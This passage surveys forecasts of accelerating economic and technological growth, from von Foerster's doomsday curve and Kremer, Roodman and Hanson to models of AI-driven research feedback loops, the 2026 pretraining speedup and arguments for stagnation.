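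Von Foerster and his colleagues were also confident because they had calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. The comparison is circular, because it measures these errors from the date the formula gave in 1960, which was itself only a prediction. The calculation shows that the curve had been a stable description of the past, but not whether population would continue to follow it.

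Why the formula failed matters more than the date. Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth to rising incomes. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that greater mastery of nature would always mean faster population growth, but as people became richer, they chose to have fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the curve, instead blames the formula's lack of any limit on resources, which would be a good explanation if hunger or disease had slowed growth. Von Foerster's 1960 article proposed a control mechanism to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. Family size has since fallen to about that level, mostly without such a mechanism.

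### More people, more ideas

Kremer built a model to explain why population growth had accelerated. He assumed that output depends on technology, labor and a fixed amount of land. As more people share the land, income per person falls until people can only just replace themselves, and population stops growing. For most of history, then, better technology increased population rather than income per person.

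He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention takes no more work to make if a million people use it than if ten do, so a larger population improves its technology faster. Better technology then supports more people. Together, the two assumptions make the population growth rate proportional to population, which is Roodman's equation with *B* = 1.

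Kremer tested this against his million years of population estimates and found that the growth rate rose with population. The relationship also held in the data after 200 BC alone and in three other published sets of population estimates.

His most original test uses regions that lost contact with one another. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If the model is right, regions with more land, and so more people, should have developed faster. By about 1500, the ranking of the regions by technology matched their ranking by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that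 if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120.

This is better evidence than a curve fitted to uncertain numbers, but it is only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had more plants and animals that could be domesticated. The test supports the idea that larger populations innovate more, but it can't show how strong the effect is.

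A fuller version of Kremer's model also accounts for the slowdown since the 1960s. In this version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Richer people have fewer children, so population growth eventually falls. Kremer added this more than twenty years after the slowdown began, so it wasn't a prediction. But it means the same process could have caused both the acceleration and its end.

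### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The economy can keep accelerating even with fewer births, because output can grow through higher incomes instead. Roodman therefore studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series begins in 10,000 BC at 1.6 billion dollars, with 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each, and ends in 2019 at about 74 trillion dollars.

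Roodman fitted a version of the hyperbolic equation that includes random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention affects everything after it. In some simulated histories, the economy took off before 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the model gave a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output would never become infinite, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than almost certain. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side.

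These figures assume that the model's equation is right, as Roodman acknowledges, so the range covers only random events and errors in estimating the constants. He doesn't expect infinite output, and interprets the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up, such as the time people need to adopt an invention. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy grew explosively and then crashed. He concludes that the human system is probably less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could either grow explosively or collapse.

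Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. All four points since 1990 were surprisingly low. If the model were right, these surprises would have been scattered at random, but growth was too sudden in the Industrial Revolution and has been too slow recently to fit the curve. On a smooth curve with *B* = 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047, the world economy would have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7 percent a year.

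*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson's preferred version has three such periods since the first humans.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

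The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's model blends farming gradually into industry. By his estimates, the world was still in the middle of that change when he revised the paper in 2000. He suggests that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size.

In each new mode, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If another mode brought a similar speedup, the economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century. He was extrapolating from two or three transitions, and his estimates of the timing were poor: if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, its successor should have appeared in 1976 or 1996.

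Growth since then has also been slower than his figure for industry implied. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and the doubling time should have fallen toward 6.3 years as the transition continued. According to Roodman, the next doubling took 19 years.

### How much of the record is guesswork?

Both approaches depend on estimates of how fast the world was growing thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found that most of the evidence is extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, two historians whose population figures are widely used, on their own methods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."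 Economic data don't provide an independent check, because they are based on population estimates too. DeLong (1998), Hanson's main source, derived output in the distant past from population estimates, and Roodman's first figure is a guess at population multiplied by a subsistence income.

Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend, and he thinks a one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well. He also examined archaeological data that economists had not used before, and concluded that the most reliable series were, if anything, slightly at odds with a hyperbola.

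Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism, pointing out that even if estimates of ancient growth are wrong by a large factor, the true rates must have been tiny. This is a good defense of the claim that growth is faster now than it was then, but the dispute is about what happened in between. By Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.06 percent a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was one and a half times what he assumed, growth was slightly slower in the later period, and estimates of world population at that time are too uncertain to rule this out.

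Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted this point in a reply to Garfinkel but drew a different conclusion. Without the doubtful data, he argued, there is less evidence both for and against a smooth acceleration. The much better data since 1500 show growth speeding up over several centuries. A model with three constant rates fits this pattern badly, even though it has more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better.

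Roodman also replies that much of Garfinkel's criticism concerns whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which is the case *B* = 1. A hyperbola with any *B* above zero still reaches infinity at a finite date. He adds that a history of separate jumps doesn't rule out a singularity. If each new growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last and arrives after a similar number of doublings, the jumps come faster and faster. Roodman nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that growth accelerates in jumps, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the jumps are all in the past.

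The choice between a curve and a few jumps therefore matters less than it first appears, because both are compatible with another acceleration and neither shows that one is coming. Garfinkel's criticism does, however, remove the impression that ten thousand years of measurements point to a date in the middle of this century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky similarly calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

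### Steady growth in the richest countries

The recent data are far better, and they don't show a general acceleration. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Roodman estimates that income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

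Davidson thinks the fall in birth rates helps to explain both facts. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, who had more ideas. Once richer people began to have fewer children, extra output did less to increase the number of inventors, and the feedback loop weakened. Von Foerster's formula failed because of this change, which also makes the older record a poor guide to the future unless something restores the loop. Karnofsky, Roodman and Davidson all think artificial intelligence might restore it, because people could use extra output to build more machines that do the work of inventors. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

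Even steady exponential growth may be too optimistic a description of the recent past. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence across many countries and periods that it instead grows by a constant amount. If so, productivity that grows by 1 percent this year will grow by only half a percent a year once it has doubled.

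If output followed the same pattern, the limit argument would be much weaker. An economy that added 2 percent of its *present* size every year would be only 165 times larger after 8,200 years, rather than 3 × 10⁷⁰ times. Productivity is only one part of output, so the finding doesn't establish that output grows this way, but it does show how much a long-range forecast depends on which feature of the past the forecaster expects to stay constant. Additive growth doesn't rule out sudden change either. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) found that the best description of the distant past is a series of straight lines, with occasional changes in the size of the yearly increase.

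### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on technologies rather than on the whole economy. He argues that technological progress is exponential, and calls this the "law of accelerating returns". He plots the performance of computers, communications and biotechnology, and finds that each doubles every few years. He extends these trends to predict a singularity around 2045.

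Kurzweil's date is close to Roodman's 2047, but the two forecasts don't support each other. Roodman's date is the point at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite. Kurzweil's trends are exponential and never become infinite, so he can get a date from them only by also deciding how much computing power would be enough to transform the world.

Bostrom makes three criticisms of Kurzweil's argument:

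- The exponential trends might not continue for the four decades that Kurzweil needed when Bostrom was writing.
- Kurzweil chose technologies that were improving quickly, and many others improve much more slowly. Bostrom suggests using economic growth as an overall index, because it weights every innovation by its economic importance. By that index, progress has also been roughly exponential, but far slower than in Kurzweil's chosen fields.
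- If progress really is exponential, it must be vastly faster today than in the remote past, and Bostrom doubts that this is clear, given Smil's judgment about the 1880s.

The criticism of Kurzweil's selection damages his law, as a claim about technology in general, more than it damages the forecast of a singularity. If one technology could do the work of inventors in every field, its rate of improvement would matter more than the average across technologies, and a slow average so far would not show that the technology was far away. Kurzweil would then need an argument about what computers can do, which his trend lines don't provide.

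Bostrom's appeal to Smil needs a distinction between the remote and the recent past. Karnofsky points out that in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery, which begins in 4 million BC, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He concedes that books of this kind may favor recent events, but so large an imbalance is hard to explain by bias alone. Innovation could be far faster now than in the Middle Ages and still be no faster than it was in the 1880s. That would also fit the figures for the richest countries, where incomes have grown at about the same rate since the 1880s.

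## When does discovery feed on itself, and when does it fade?

Machines that do research might restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates weakened, depending on which of two effects is stronger. A discovery can provide better tools or more researchers for the next one, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones tend to be harder.

### Research by a fixed number of people

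The economist Charles Jones included both effects in a growth model he published in 1995, and several recent models of AI research build on it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's central equation as

*Ȧ* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

- *A* is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas, and *Ȧ* is how fast it increases.
- *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each one.
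- λ, which is at most 1, measures how much researchers step on one another's toes. They duplicate work and need time to coordinate, so with λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers make only about 1.7 times as many discoveries.
- β, which is greater than zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord compares this to fishing out a pond.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, only the bottom of this fraction rises, so growth slows. With β = 0.5, each doubling of technology takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the fifth takes 80 and the tenth about 450, so progress never stops but eventually looks much like a plateau.

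Growth can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology takes about 59 percent more researchers than the one before. Jones suggested that technology had made this possible by allowing the population to grow exponentially. Kremer's model, in which the growth rate is proportional to population, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

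### Research by machines

Now suppose that machines do all the research. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available. The research workforce is then *L* = *C* × *A*, so more efficient software means a larger workforce even if nobody builds another computer. Ord notes that Davidson and colleagues use this approach in a 2026 paper. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

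*Ȧ* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, *Ȧ* is proportional to *A*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining problems are harder, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since *r* − 1 corresponds to Roodman's *B*, growth is hyperbolic whenever *r* is greater than 1.

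With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.25, and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, all the later ones together take about 63 months, so *A* becomes infinite after about 75 months. With the same λ and β = 1, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, so progress fades.

| Doubling | Time it takes, β = 0.5 | Total time so far | Time it takes, β = 1 | Total time so far |
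|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5th | 6 months | 44 months | 2 years | 7 years |
| 9th | 3 months | 60 months | 4 years | 20 years |
| 13th | 6 weeks | 67 months | 8 years | 45 years |
| 20th | 2 weeks | 73 months | 27 years | 164 years |

Twenty doublings make the software about a million times as efficient. Whether they take six years or more than 150 depends here on a single number, which nobody has measured well.

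In both halves of the table, machines do all the designing and each generation is better than the last, but only the first half contains an intelligence explosion. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection and add that the loop can also fail because it runs short of something other than ideas.

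The limited evidence favors the first case. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a ratio called the returns to research effort. In Jones's symbols this is λ/β, which is 1.5 in the first example and 0.75 in the second. Progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who estimated the ratio in three subfields from the history of AI progress and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If the ratio stayed that high after machines had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise to ten times today's in about 18 months.

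Chan and colleagues concede that this result relies on limited data and simplified models. The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research and computing power was growing quickly, so the estimates may not apply to a workforce of machines with a fixed supply of computers.

The model could also underestimate how fast progress would be. Ord points out that it describes an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence, because *A* measures how much work the machines do. Machines could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent, and presumably would whenever this brought faster progress. He therefore sees the model as something like a lower bound.

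### Explosive growth without an end date

In equations of this form, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of assuming that *Ȧ* is proportional to a power of *A*. He replaces the power with a general function *f*(*A*) and adds up the time that each small gain takes. The time needed to reach infinity from a starting level *A*₀ is

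*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity.

An end date exists only if this integral is finite. His counterexample is *Ȧ* = *A* log *A*. The growth rate, log *A*, rises without limit as *A* grows, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is infinite, so *A* remains finite on every date.

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3, so that doubling number *n* takes 12/*n* months, progress keeps speeding up. But the total time, 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) months, grows without limit as doublings are added, so there is no date by which infinitely many have taken place.

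Growth without an end date isn't necessarily slower. This sequence completes 20 doublings in about 43 months, while the earlier example, which has an end date, takes 73. So how soon AI research would change the world has little to do with whether its growth curve has an end date.

Economists might object that *A* log *A* is a very special function. They already call exponential growth a knife-edge case, because it requires *r* to be exactly 1, and Ord's functions fall in the tiny gap between *r* = 1 and anything larger. Ord answers that the gap looks tiny only if we assume the function is a power of *A*. If the true function is unknown, it might be one of his. This is a fair reply, but it gives no positive reason to think that AI research follows such a function.

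Ord's other correction is to include the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In equations like Jones's, every improvement immediately begins to help with the next. In practice, developers first have to train a new model, test it and put it to work. If this always takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

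Suppose that each generation takes three months. The first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times as capable as the first, the third eight times as capable as the second, and so on. The tenth generation arrives after two and a half years and is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as capable as the starting point. That rate of progress is absurd, but capability is still finite then and on any later date. Now suppose instead that the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into one year, so even a small fixed gain from each would make capability infinite by the end of that year.

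Chan and colleagues note that a training run can currently take three months or more. In the example with β = 0.5, the software is already more than 250 times as efficient as at the start by the ninth doubling, which takes only three months. Developers might shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model instead of training a new one from scratch, or by finding ways to train with less computation. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much shorter the loop could get. Ord expects that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer reduce the generation time.

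### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask what self-sustaining acceleration in AI would require, defining it as faster and faster progress in capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labor and computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for any dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Readers could easily mistake this difference in definition for a disagreement about how likely an explosion is.

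Their central loop has two steps. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems improve the algorithms further. They measure each step by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is Jones's exponent 1 − β. If the total is greater than 1, acceleration sustains itself; if it is less, progress fades once the outside inputs stop growing.

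The earlier example fits this scheme. With β = 0.5, the direct effect is 0.5. If 1 percent more efficiency adds 1 percent to the machine workforce, and this brings 0.75 percent more discoveries, the loop's strength is 0.75. The total is then 1.25, the same as *r*. But if the work also needed people or equipment in short supply, and 1 percent more machine labor brought only 0.4 percent more discoveries, the total would be 0.9 and progress would fade.

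Cunningham and colleagues compare the condition with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision.

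The research group Epoch AI, which publishes the index, gives GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) a score of about 158.5. If each point raises research productivity by 9 percent, this gain of about 8.5 points would roughly double productivity. At 15 percent per point, it would more than triple it. AI systems could therefore make research much faster and still fall short of the threshold.

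The 9 percent estimate is the less reliable of the two, because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the effect on research as a whole could be larger or smaller. Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the effect has been increasing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. Even if it does, elasticities can change, so progress might accelerate by itself for a while and then slow down again.

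### What could hold up AI research

The research loop depends on more than ideas. Chan and colleagues consider whether it could be limited by computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, or slow processes such as training runs.

Computing power matters because researchers have to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. But small experiments may be enough, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to larger ones. Chan and colleagues regard this question as open.

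Data may be just as important. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known methods for building language models with public text collections, both from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models using these combinations and found that better data had made training about 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of the largest models, machines good at designing models would be working on the smaller source of progress. But some of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering and selecting text, which machines might also learn to do.

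According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works less well where checking an answer is slow or expensive, as in biology.

Tasks that machines can't do become more important as machines take over the rest. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. If that work took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research and development as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster (1 / 0.74). If AI's share were 90 percent, the work could go at most ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred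 times, with the limit disappearing only when people had nothing left to do.

Judging what to study may be among the last tasks to be automated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. But Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Choosing between ideas may be easier for AI systems than coming up with them.

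Davidson and colleagues treat AI research as part of a network of innovation, in which progress in one field supports progress in others. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips provide more computing power for software research. Chan and colleagues report their finding that fast enough advances in automating both software and hardware could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. A feedback loop through hardware would take longer, because companies usually need years to build factories and data centers.

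### The speedup of 2026

In late 2026, AI companies published unusually detailed figures on their own progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The better its predictions, the lower the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of what developers do afterwards just harnesses the intelligence that comes from this stage.

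*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in nine months of 2026 than in the previous four years.

This looks like the start of an explosion in large part because the earlier years were so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. It also mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

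LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a mundane explanation for the speedup in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. If so, the speedup should end once this backlog is used up.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR sees Anthropic's loss falling faster in 2026 too, but the change is less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR warns against comparing the two companies' figures directly because they used different test data. It now also gives a range of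 four to ten for OpenAI's speedup, depending on how it fits the trend.

Broader measures of capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason. According to Techkoll, they think that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. A model that uses it better can score much higher on tests even if its pretraining loss barely changes.

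Lorica (2026), for example, notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

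If the METR researchers are right, OpenAI's progress came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before 2026, and has come more from pretraining since then. Overall capability could have risen at a steady rate even as its main source changed. This explanation is a hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but it is a good reason not to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold speedup in overall AI progress.

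Other measures do show that progress has accelerated, though by less. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of the four, and the best fit was a jump when reasoning models appeared in 2024, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and therefore train models intensively.

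METR also studied Anthropic's progress from the inside. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but found no decisive evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster over the same period. He takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labor barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration only once progress reached several times today's pace. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but "far from inevitable".

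The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI agents doing research caused the speedup at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, he points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, about a year earlier, when AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Each company sped up once and then continued at a fairly steady pace. Both speedups may simply have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic did later.

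After a one-time improvement in method, progress would continue at a faster rate, whereas a feedback loop would keep increasing the rate over time, even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Companies have kept adding both, so the published curves don't yet show which is happening.

### From faster AI research to a different economy

Even an intelligence explosion might at first change little outside AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, such as improving scores in AI research, and broad ones, valuable throughout the economy. Machines could become extremely good at making AI algorithms more efficient without becoming much better at running a hospital or building a bridge.

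Physical work also takes time that more intelligence may not save. Chan and colleagues mention scientific experiments, supply chains for specialized materials, and compliance with regulation. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine, for example, but people would still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each patient.

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic study of this problem to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out in 2017 how automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode, and why it might not. When machines make one part of the economy much more productive, as happened with farming, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Growth then depends increasingly on the parts that are essential but hard to improve, which Charles Jones calls weak links in his 2026 review *A.I. and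 Our Economic Future*.

The arithmetic is the same as for AI research. If people need every kind of work in fixed proportions, and machines take over half of it at no cost, workers can move to the other half and output doubles. Output then stops growing unless people get better at the remaining work or machines take over more of it. If the share left to people halved every ten years, output would double every ten years, or grow by about 7 percent a year.

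Real economies are more flexible than this, because people can often replace an expensive service with a cheap product. The limit also disappears if machines can eventually do everything, because output can then be invested in more machines, which produce more output. Cunningham and colleagues add that a richer economy can pay for more computing power and data, which might relieve some of the shortages that hold AI research back.

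Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), including regulation and bottlenecks in production. They judged most unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that growth about ten times as fast as today's was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor. But they did not think anyone could be highly confident of this, partly because they could not rule out strict regulation or physical bottlenecks.

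The bottlenecks would have to be very strong to preserve business as usual. If machines took over 90 percent of all work during the next 50 years and people remained indispensable for the rest, automation alone would still raise output tenfold. That would add about 4.7 percentage points a year to growth from other sources, more than doubling the world economy's present growth rate.

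## Could progress run down by itself?

If machines don't take over most research, progress will keep depending on people, and two trends could together bring it almost to a halt. Each advance tends to take more research than the last, and in most rich countries women have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking. Because both trends are already under way, stagnation is the most plausible way for the future to stay like the present without a disaster or a decision to stop.

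### What an advance costs

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured diminishing returns to research in several industries. The paper defines research productivity as the yearly growth that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the average wage of a highly skilled worker. Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year.

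Computer chips are their best-known example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start. The most cautious way of counting the industry's research gives a factor of 8.

Crops and medicine show a similar pattern. The crop figures below count only research on seeds. The disease figures count published clinical trials and measure results in years of life saved.

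| What research improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6 times higher | 12 times lower |
| Breast cancer mortality | 1975–2006 | 16 times higher | 23 times lower |
| Heart disease mortality | 1968–2011 | 24 times higher | 25 times lower |
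| US productivity as a whole | since the 1930s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower |

Research productivity has not fallen steadily in every field. Cotton research became more productive, if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s. After that, the gain from each published trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. The number of new drugs per unit of research fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find before they get harder.

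### Are ideas really the problem?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By 2017, chips were tens of millions of times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again took more people. In absolute terms, chip researchers had become far more productive, each adding roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year in 2014 as in 1971, by the paper's figures. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

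The objection matters much less for crops. Yields only roughly doubled, so counting bushels instead of percentages would change the result for corn by a factor of about two, and research productivity would still have fallen more than twentyfold. The objection doesn't affect the medical figures, which already count years of life instead of percentages.

A newer challenge concerns the step from ideas to growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. It found that patents per unit of research rose, while firms' growth fell after accounting for growth in their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

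Both sets of findings could be true, because a patent isn't a fixed amount of invention. If the average patent now covers a smaller advance, firms could produce more patents per researcher and still find large improvements more expensive. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers another partial explanation. In its model, inventors work on increasingly different problems, which makes each invention more valuable but harder for others to build on. The paper attributes about 40 percent of the long-run fall in US research productivity to this. The fall in growth per researcher is well established, but it doesn't prove that the world is running out of things to discover.

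### Has growth already peaked?

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the economist Robert Gordon thinks that the fast growth of the past 250 years may have been a one-time event. He attributes it to three industrial revolutions: steam and railroads, then electricity, engines and plumbing, and finally computers. He considers the inventions of 1870 to 1900 the most important by far. In 1885, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work, which can happen only once. Passenger travel sped up until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958, and hasn't become faster since. Computers brought only a brief revival of growth between 1996 and 2004.

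Gordon adds six "headwinds" that slow the US economy, some of which other countries share: an aging workforce, problems in education, inequality, global competition, environmental costs and debt. In a scenario he calls a fantasy, growth in income per person falls to 0.2 percent a year by 2100, about the rate in Britain between 1300 and 1700. Even so, average income almost doubles between 2007 and 2100, from $44,800 to $87,000. The economy would be close to a standstill only after that, when incomes would take about 350 years to double.

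His point about one-time inventions is weaker than it looks. Every invention happens only once, including those made while growth was speeding up. Growth therefore depends on a supply of new inventions, and we can't tell from a list of old ones that the supply has ended.

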